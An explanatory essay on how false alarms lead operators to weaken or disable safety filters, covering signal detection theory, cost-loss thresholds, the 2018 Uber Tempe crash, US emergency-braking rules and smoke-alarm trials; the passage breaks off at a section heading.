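# How false positives lead operators to weaken safety filters

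## Why an uncertain filter must choose between two errors

A safety filter is a component that checks actions or requests and blocks, replaces or warns about those it classifies as dangerous. Examples include a car's automatic emergency brake, a cockpit's ground-proximity alarm, a pop-up alerting a doctor that two drugs interact badly, and the classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that screens requests to an AI chat assistant. Because these filters work from incomplete information, they can intervene against something harmless (a false positive) or let a real hazard through (a miss).

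Designers build safety filters to prevent misses, and they accept many false positives to do so. Those false positives mostly burden operators, meaning whoever can adjust, override or switch off the filter, such as a pilot, a clinician, an ordinary user, a company or an agency. An operator who tires of needless interruptions can loosen the filter, which then catches fewer hazards than its designers intended, and sometimes fewer than if they had made it less sensitive from the start. Psychologists call part of this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him.

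### The bag and the child

A car with an automatic brake is travelling at city speed toward something pale, low and moving. Its sensor readings fit both a plastic bag blowing across the road and a small child, and the car can either brake hard or carry on.

A car with automatic braking may get sensor readings that could come from either a plastic bag or a child. If it brakes for all of these readings, it won't run over a child it mistook for a bag, but it will make emergency stops for litter, which jolt its passengers and surprise the driver behind. If it never brakes for them, the ride is smoother, but the car won't stop when the object is a child. No brake setting avoids both errors as long as bags and children produce some of the same readings.

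Many filters combine their readings into a score that estimates how dangerous the situation is, and intervene when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car stop for more children but also for more bags, and raising it does the reverse, so moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Discrimination, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is how well the scores separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. A sharper camera, or software that has learned from more footage of bags, improves discrimination, so the car can make fewer errors of both kinds.

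Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, is the standard tool for separating these two properties. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that it measures bias (where the threshold lies) and accuracy (how good the discrimination is) independently, and that it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two working together. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that these measures require two rates, which are how often the detector responds when the signal is present and how often it responds when the signal is absent. If a vendor reports only that a filter catches 99% of hazards, a buyer still needs to know how often it intervenes when there is no hazard, because a filter that intervenes every time catches 100%.

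In cars, timing complicates the choice. The sensor reading gets clearer as the car approaches a hazard, but the distance left for stopping shrinks. Jones's master's thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, treats this as a fundamental trade-off. An earlier warning gives the driver more room to react but is more likely to prove unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard has gone away. Even with a perfect camera, a car could brake unnecessarily for a child who is about to step off the kerb but then steps back.

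### When the filter should intervene

How many bags is it worth stopping for? Let *c* be the cost of a needless intervention and *h* the cost of a missed hazard, and count correct decisions as free. Suppose that in the situation at hand the probability of a real hazard is *r*. Intervening is a mistake only if the situation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *r*)·*c*. Holding back is a mistake only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is *r*·*h*. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

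*r*·*h* > (1 − *r*)·*c*, which rearranges to ***r* > *c*/(*c* + *h*)**.

If hitting a child is 10,000 times worse than stopping for a bag, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, and the car should brake whenever the chance of a child is higher than that. Just above the threshold, nearly every stop is for a bag. The filter is set to block these probably harmless cases so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and they make up its safety margin. A large number of false positives therefore doesn't prove that the filter is malfunctioning. When *h* is much larger than *c*, the filter should produce many of them, assuming that the values of *h* and *c* are about right and the filter's probabilities are accurate.

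Weather forecasters have long used the same rule in different notation. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's villagers, with some invented prices. Six villagers who each lose an hour of work at $10 pay $60 to answer a cry of wolf. A wolf that finds the flock undefended takes perhaps three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The villagers pay the cost of responding, *C*, whether or not there is a wolf, so the boy should cry out when the probability of a wolf exceeds *C*/*L*, where *L* is the loss. (This is the formula above with *c* = *C* and *h* = *L* − *C*.) Here the ratio is 0.1, so as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false without the villagers being worse off for answering them all. In the fable, they stopped responding when about two in three alarms had been false.

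### Base rates and precision

The threshold rule applies to one situation at a time, but an operator judges the filter by the share of all its interventions that turned out to be necessary. This share is the filter's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all checked situations that are really dangerous.

Here is an example with round numbers. One situation in 10,000 is dangerous (*p* = 0.0001). The filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones (*d* = 0.99) and intervenes in 1% of the harmless ones (*f* = 0.01). Over a million situations there are 100 real hazards, of which the filter catches 99. There are also 999,900 harmless situations, and 1% of those comes to 9,999 false positives. So the operator sees 10,098 interventions, of which 99 were justified. In general,

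precision = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*),

which here is just under 1%. A filter that sounds close to perfect on paper is wrong about 99 times out of every 100 that it speaks up.

The false-positive rate in the example is 1%, because the filter intervenes in 1% of harmless situations. This is easy to confuse with the share of interventions that are false, which is 99%. Roulston and Smith use "false alarm rate" for the share of interventions that are false, but in signal detection theory, it means the share of harmless situations that trigger an intervention. A quoted rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of.

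The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, gives a similar example. Its hypothetical warning system detects 99.9% of hazards and sounds in 5.94% of safe situations. If the hazard is present one time in a thousand, only about one alarm in 60 is true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied the same kind of analysis to cars and found that even sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates would mostly give false warnings, because collisions are rare.

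Because real hazards are rare, operators also have few experiences that might change their minds about the filter. The National Research Council notes that a pilot may fly for decades without needing the kind of evasive action that a collision-avoidance system orders. In the worked example, if each intervention has an independent 1% chance of being justified, about 37% of operators will encounter no real hazard in their first hundred interventions. An operator who concludes from this that the filter is useless is reasoning sensibly, but from too small a sample.

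Some false positives may be worth keeping. The National Research Council cites Farber and Paley, who worried in 1993 about car collision warning systems that never gave a false alarm. A typical driver might have a serious rear-end collision only once or twice in a lifetime, and might not react promptly if the first warning he or she ever heard came just before the crash. Occasional alerts in situations that could have become collisions, but that the driver would probably have avoided, may serve as practice. This was speculation rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason not to assume that the ideal false-positive rate is zero.

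### Whether the operator should leave it on

Precision of 1% sounds damning. Whether it justifies switching the filter off depends on the costs.

Without a filter, the expected cost of each situation is *p*·*h*. With it, the cost of hazards falls by *p*·*d*·*h*, since the filter catches a fraction *d* of them, and the cost of needless interventions rises from nothing to (1 − *p*)·*f*·*c*. The filter is worth leaving on when

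***p*·*d*·*h* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*c***.

Rearranging this shows that precision must exceed *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is the same threshold rule applied to the filter's average intervention instead of to a single case.

If *c* is 1 and *h* is 10,000, the filter prevents an average loss of 0.99 per situation and causes an average loss of about 0.01. The loss it prevents is about a hundred times the loss it causes, so anyone who counted both in full would keep the filter.

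Operators often do not bear the full harm of both errors. The driver loses time and comfort at every needless stop, while most of the harm of a miss falls on the child. Suppose the operator bears all of *c* but only 1% of *h*, so that a miss counts as a loss of 100 to the operator. The filter then prevents an average loss to the operator of only 0.0099 per situation, while the loss from needless stops is still 0.009999. The operator now gains slightly by switching the filter off, though one who bore 2% of the harm would keep it on. The example also assumes that the operator knows the base rate and feels each interruption as exactly one unit. An operator who found interruptions ten times as irritating would need to bear about 10% of the harm before the filter seemed worthwhile.

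Raising a filter's threshold is a less crude response than switching it off. In the textbook version of signal detection theory, harmless and dangerous cases each produce scores that follow a bell curve, and discrimination is the distance between the two peaks. That distance is 4.65 standard deviations for both the National Research Council's hypothetical system and a filter with 99% detection and 1% false positives, so the two are in effect one filter at two thresholds. The table compares these thresholds with a higher one and with switching the filter off, giving results per million situations at the base rate of 1 in 10,000.

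| Threshold | Hazards caught, of 100 | False positives | Precision | Total cost to everyone (*h* = 10,000) | Cost to the operator (*h* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9 | 59,400 | 0.2% | 60,400 | 59,400 |
| Middle | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 10,100 |
| High | 90 | 370 | 19% | 100,400 | 1,400 |
| Filter off | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Of the four options, the middle threshold gives the lowest total loss across everyone, and it is almost exactly where the *c*/(*c* + *h*) rule would put it. The operator would much prefer the high threshold. If the operator has only an off switch, the choice is between a loss to the operator of 10,100 with the filter on and 10,000 with it off. The operator turns it off, and the total loss rises fiftyfold. If the designer had shipped the high threshold instead, the operator would have left the filter on. The total loss would have been five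 times that of the middle threshold and a tenth of that with no filter.

The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the 370 comes from the extremes, where real scores seldom follow a bell curve. The ordering is more reliable. When the operator bears little of the harm and can turn the filter off, the threshold that would be best if nobody touched the filter can be a poor one to ship.

A filter that is better at telling hazards from harmless cases removes much of the conflict. If engineers halved the false-positive rate of the middle setting while still catching 99 hazards, the operator's cost would fall to about 5,100, well below the cost of switching the filter off.

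### Counting the people who stop listening

Some operators will keep a filter that others abandon. If both groups face the same hazards, the share of hazards a filter stops across all operators is its detection rate multiplied by the share of operators who keep it on. If 60% of operators keep a filter that catches 99% of hazards, it stops 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4% of all hazards. If 95% keep a filter that catches 90%, it stops 85.5%. To match that, about 86% of operators would have to keep the more sensitive filter.

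Roulston and Smith turned this idea into a model in which the share of people who act on a warning depends on how freely the forecaster issues warnings. They write the share as *q* = *t*^λ, where *t* is the probability threshold for issuing a warning (they call it *p*_w) and λ measures intolerance of false alarms. When λ is 0, everybody obeys every warning. When λ is 1, a forecaster who warns at a 30% probability gets 30% compliance. At higher values of λ, people respond only to near-certainties.

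In the simplest case, λ is 1, all forecast probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, and precautions cost almost nothing. The ordinary rule would then have the forecaster warn at the slightest chance of danger, but almost none of the intolerant users would act on the warnings. With a threshold of *t*, warnings precede a share 1 − *t*² of dangerous events and a share *t* of the public acts on them, so the protection is *t*·(1 − *t*²). At a threshold of 10%, warnings precede 99% of events and a tenth of the public responds, so protection is about 10%. Protection is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. Warnings then precede only two thirds of events, but protection rises to 38%.

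That result is close to the 60% threshold that the Met Office, the UK's weather service, was using for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith say that 60% looks too high under the standard analysis, because precautions cost little compared with storm damage, but that imperfect compliance could justify it. They do not claim that the Met Office chose the threshold for that reason.

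In the general version of the model, raising the threshold is a less promising way to fix a filter. Roulston and Smith let high-probability forecasts become rare, as they are for extreme events, and searched numerically for the best threshold. With precautions costing 1% of the potential loss, the improvement was largest when users were only slightly intolerant (λ around 0.2) and confident forecasts were common. In that case, raising the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.30 cut the expected cost by more than half. When users were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, the best threshold gave an improvement of less than 5%, because such users respond only to almost certain warnings, which the forecaster can rarely give.

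The second case is more worrying because most safety filters deal with rare hazards. The filter in the table avoids it only because its discrimination is good enough to still catch 90 hazards in 100 at a precision of 19%. A weaker filter facing the same base rate would have no acceptable threshold, so its designers would have to improve its discrimination or change how people respond.

It may be possible to change how people respond to warnings. The curve linking threshold to compliance is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that the true relationship is poorly understood and that compliance may depend on recent false alarms or on what the neighbours are doing. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily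 to the next warning. Mackie also reports that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with a high proportion of false alarms, so explanation probably reduces the effect without eliminating it. The National Research Council similarly suggests telling users of automated alarms in advance that false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare.

Roulston and Smith would go further and have forecasters publish probabilities, leaving each user to decide how to respond. According to earlier research summarised in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), such probabilities can improve people's decisions, but not to the optimal level. Publishing probabilities is a good option for storm warnings, where people have hours to decide. An automatic brake must act too quickly for the driver to weigh a 3% chance that a child is ahead, so somebody has to choose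 its threshold beforehand.

### Ignoring alarms, and other ways to weaken a filter

The formulas describe what a calculating operator would do, and evidence that real operators do something similar goes back decades. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a paper titled *Why are people turning off our alarms?* The National Research Council cites it directly after its calculation of one true alarm in 60, and finds it unsurprising that many operators ignore, mistrust and turn off alarms that have been false too often. Peryer (2005), writing about the sounds of flight-deck alerts, cites the same paper on a different complaint, that pilots often find the alerts intrusive and aversive. This affects the size of *c*. A harsh noise during a difficult landing disturbs a pilot more than a discreet light, even if both are wrong equally often, so part of what looks like intolerance of false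 positives may be dislike of how the alarm delivers them.

Much of the later literature uses terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on people and automation. They define misuse as relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses did not consider the base rate. "Commonly" is their judgement as reviewers, and they give no percentage. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to misuse or disuse. The paper does not treat more trust as always better, since an operator who believes a filter never misses may stop watching the road.

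Operators weaken a filter whenever they change it so that it catches fewer hazards, and they can do this in several ways. The most orderly is to raise its threshold, which reduces interruptions but also detects fewer hazards. As the table shows, this can be worthwhile. Operators can also add a delay, which makes the filter wait before acting in case a doubtful reading clears up. Uber's test vehicle had such a delay when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Even if the filter recognises hazards as well as before, a delay can make it useless, because a correct decision that comes too late to stop the car counts as a miss.

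An exemption turns the filter down or off in particular circumstances. The National Research Council describes a DC-9 airliner whose software made the wind-shear warning less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving. This reduced nuisance alarms, as intended, but it also kept the warning from sounding when the aircraft flew into a severe microburst, a violent downdraught, at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. Average figures hide this danger because a filter may still catch 99% of hazards overall and almost none where the exemption applies.

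In habitual override, the filter works as before, but people stop acting on its messages because they dismiss them by reflex or no longer notice them. Failing to notice them is a sign of alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many alerts that needed no action. Checking only whether the filter works would not reveal either problem. *Critical Alarms* (Konrad, 2010) quotes a New York Times report on the 2009 Washington subway crash, which killed nine people. According to the report, National Transportation Safety Board investigators attributed the crash partly to train dispatchers who had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week.

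The simplest workaround is to switch the alarm off. The same newspaper report mentions an oil worker's testimony that someone deliberately disabled an explosive-gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig months before the 2010 disaster. Rules do not always prevent this. The National Research Council borrows the phrase "creative disablement" for what operators tend to do when a regulation or company policy requires them to use a device they distrust. Because such workarounds often break the rules, operators have good reason not to report how many false alarms led to them, and designers may never learn that the threshold was wrong.

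## Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, was driving itself. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone.

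Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second because it was worried about false alarms. Weakening the filter in this way does not fully explain the fatal crash, because the software had already failed to recognise the danger for more than four seconds before the delay began. A second emergency braking system, built into the car by Volvo, was off for a different reason. An attentive driver could also probably have stopped in time.

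Most of what follows comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash. The NTSB calls the woman at the wheel the "vehicle operator". She could take over from the software but couldn't change how it braked. Uber controlled how the software braked and was the operator that weakened this filter.

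### Four seconds of changing labels

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and how that type of object usually moves. If it labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, it would normally predict that the object would continue along the lane.

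This method worked badly for a person walking a bicycle across a road. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The goals it could give pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one.

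The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects the pedestrian; software predicts no conflict |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
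| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change of label, otherwise travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
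| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before the impact, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software could not distinguish a person crossing the road from a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane, or from a stationary object. A more cautious braking threshold would have helped little, because the software was predicting that nothing would enter the car's path. The pedestrian's successive positions showed her moving towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them.

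Uber knew that pedestrians crossed roads away from crosswalks, but its software wasn't designed to account for this. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. The company also trained its drivers for such encounters, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

### What "action suppression" meant

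Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would require either braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (7 m/s², or about 0.7 g) or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed (5 m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, so the jerk limit governed how suddenly the car could brake.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The safety driver was supposed to take control during that second, but the software did not alert her that suppression had started.

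If the danger remained after that second and the car could still avoid a collision within the same two limits, the software braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking to its permitted maximum to make the collision less severe.

Together, these rules prevented the software from ever braking firmly for a serious hazard that stayed where it was, rather than just delaying the braking by a second. The software began the wait only if its permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A second later, a car that hasn't slowed down is closer to the hazard and needs to brake even harder. So the software would brake firmly after the wait only if the hazard had eased in the meantime, perhaps because the car in front had sped up or a pedestrian had stepped back.

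At 45 mph, a car that obeys both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. If the software first detected a stationary obstacle in its lane closer than that and couldn't steer around it, the car would wait for a second, then slow gently and hit the obstacle unless the safety driver stepped in.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software identified a hazard that didn't exist and made the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. The company relied on the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency.

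The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. False braking can cause this kind of crash, but so can braking for a real hazard. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed a false alarm, or link them to the decision to suppress braking. If the system missed a real hazard, it could hurt people outside the car, who had no say in that decision.

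### How much difference the second made

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from speed *v* in distance *d* takes a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). As a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car therefore needed to brake at 19.3²/(2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s², to stop before the point of impact.

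That is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but within the car's physical capability. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. So at 1.2 seconds, the collision was unavoidable under Uber's rules but, in theory, just avoidable with full and immediate braking. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

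Removing only the one-second wait would have helped much less. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum, longer than the time left. If the software had started braking at once but kept both limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which pedestrians are far more likely to survive. These estimates ignore any brake lag and the extra time a slower car would have given the pedestrian to get clear.

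By this estimate, the wait added roughly 4 to 9 mph to the impact speed, and the restriction on sudden braking added at least as much. The NTSB gives Uber's reason for the wait but not for the jerk limit. The limit may have come from the same wish to avoid violent manoeuvres, but that is a guess.

### Why Volvo's brake was off

Volvo built the XC90 with City Safety, a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The system was active when a person was driving and switched off automatically when Uber's software took over.

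According to both Volvo and Uber, Uber disabled Volvo's emergency brake for a different reason than it suppressed its own. They told the NTSB that the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. They also said that if the two systems issued conflicting commands, the car's brake module had no way to prioritise one over the other. The NTSB accepted that the decision was a response to technical problems, but criticised Uber for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it, since Uber's system, unlike Volvo's, would not brake to soften a collision.

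Volvo then simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of her movements, each in a straight line at a constant pace. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes at 1.4 seconds. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

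These results are impressive, but Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is generous for a night-time crash involving a person in dark clothes. The simulation also had the system working at the edge of its specifications. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the simulated brakes came on.

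Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course using a standard XC90, the same model of car, at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe was travelling.

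In simulation, Volvo's City Safety system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency and started waiting instead of braking. None of these tests measured how often City Safety braked unnecessarily. It was standard equipment on a car sold to the public, which suggests that its false positives were tolerable, but a fair comparison of the two designs would also need their rate.

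### How far false alarms explain the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. A television programme streamed to her account for the whole drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

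Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. When police slowly repeated the approach at night in the same car, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away.

The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the distracted safety driver. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop monitoring a system closely because it usually works. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. The driver had completed the same route 73 times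 in autonomous mode. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Some of Uber's other decisions had made the safety driver's attention matter more. Until autumn 2017 the company put two employees in each vehicle, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. In about the ten months before the crash, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, so it had reason to know that some drivers weren't watching the road.

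The NTSB said that the brief delay from action suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe, and found that withholding hard braking in these cases increased the risks of testing on public roads. Its statement of probable cause does not name either feature.

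Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because of false positives, which is strong evidence of its motive. The evidence that false positives caused the death is much weaker, because concern about them doesn't explain why the software kept relabelling the pedestrian, why Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off or why the driver was watching television. Without a published figure for how often Uber's cars detected hazards that weren't there, nobody outside the company can judge whether the delay was proportionate.

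The delay shows how a filter can come to depend on a safeguard that its designers haven't made sure will work. Suppressing doubtful interventions might be reasonable when an alert person is ready to decide instead. Uber gave its operator one second to do so, didn't tell her when that second began, and assumed she was already watching the road.

### What changed when Uber resumed testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effects as it went, and then removed it. The software would now brake in an emergency even if braking could only make a collision less severe, and it could apply the brakes four times as suddenly. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for choosing between competing brake commands. These changes resolved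 the original conflict, so Volvo's system could stay on while Uber's software was driving.

Uber reported no increase in hard braking for falsely detected emergencies. Even if false alarms were the reason for the delay, this is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the new tests were much easier. Uber had previously driven at 45 mph, but now drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can therefore wait to brake until it is much closer to an object, when its sensors usually have a clearer view.

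The software had also improved, so the effect of removing the delay can't be isolated. It now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, so it doesn't show how well the software would handle an unfamiliar case. Still, a car that recognises a pedestrian that early can avoid a collision without either braking violently or waiting.

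The NTSB also noted that regulators can encourage companies to weaken their filters. California required companies to report each year how often their automated systems disengaged and handed control back to a person. Critics, among them Koopman and Osyk in 2019, argued that this made cautious developers look worse, because a developer could report fewer disengagements by raising the threshold at which its system disengaged, leaving the car to drive itself closer to the limits of safety.

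### A Tesla recall and the US braking rule

A company that can update its cars remotely can introduce false positives, or remove a filter, across a whole fleet at once. In October 2021, a Tesla software update caused some cars to issue false collision warnings or brake unexpectedly. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 vehicles (recall 21V-846) and corrected the fault with another update. Tesla's filing with the regulator should show whether it also switched emergency braking off remotely while it prepared the fix. The episode is an example of weakening a filter only if Tesla did so, in which case its customers briefly lost some protection in exchange for relief from false alarms.

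US regulators have since written a standard that addresses both missed and unnecessary braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 requires forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024), published in the Federal Register, amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct a test involving a pedestrian hidden from view. The standard tests whether a car brakes when it should, and also checks for false positives by driving it over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. The false-positive tests should catch crude designs that stop for any large piece of metal, but they can't establish how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary driving.

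The requirements are not yet in force. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The standard also faces a court challenge, which was on hold in spring 2026 according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

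The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 2 December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). The dispute is over how well it must work. The standard requires systems to operate at up to 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead and, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), at up to 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA justified the delay partly with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that Perez quotes, called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users at further risk.

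The agency has also asked carmakers and the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. It will need that data to tell whether cars that pass the pedestrian tests are better at distinguishing real hazards from false ones or simply brake more readily.

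## Experiments on false alarms in homes and laboratories

Uber told investigators why it delayed its emergency brake, but nobody can test whether the company would have left the brake alone if there had been fewer false alarms in the months before the Tempe crash. To find out whether false alarms cause people to disable protection, researchers need to randomly assign filters with different false-positive rates to similar people and check later which filters still work. Three teams have done this with household smoke alarms, and researchers have since run a different form of the experiment with permission prompts in coding agents.

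Two of the three smoke-alarm trials found that the type of alarm more likely to go off during cooking was also more likely to stop working, often because someone had removed the battery. The third found the opposite. In laboratory experiments, false alarms slow people's responses to true ones, but a study of air traffic controllers didn't find this effect.

### Why cooking sets off some alarms more than others

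An ionization alarm runs a small, steady electric current between two electrodes and sounds when particles in the air disrupt it. A photoelectric alarm shines a beam of light past a sensor and sounds when particles scatter light into the sensor. *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households* (Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues, 2008) describes both designs and adds that photoelectric alarms cost about twice as much.

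Ionization sensors are more sensitive than photoelectric ones to the small particles that flaming fires produce. Frying and toasting also produce small particles, so an ionization alarm near a kitchen often can't distinguish cooking from a fire. The same sensitivity makes ionization alarms faster at detecting flaming fires. In tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, they sounded before photoelectric alarms in all 12 fires that started with flames. Photoelectric alarms were often considerably faster when a fire smouldered first, according to NIST's *Smoke Alarm Research*. The two types therefore differ in more than their alarm threshold. Photoelectric alarms separate cooking from fire better, but lose some time on flaming fires.

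An alarm's sensor type only roughly predicts how often it will sound needlessly. When NIST exposed eight models to toasting, frying, baking and broiling, one of the two ionization models went off more often than most of the others, but the other did about as well as the photoelectric models. Researchers comparing the two types therefore need to check that their ionization alarms produced more false alarms.

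If homes are randomly assigned one of two types of smoke alarm, people who fry every night and people who never replace a battery end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. A large difference in how many alarms still work must then come from the alarms. False alarms may not be the cause, though, because the two types might also differ in other ways, such as how fast they drain a battery.

### Disconnected batteries

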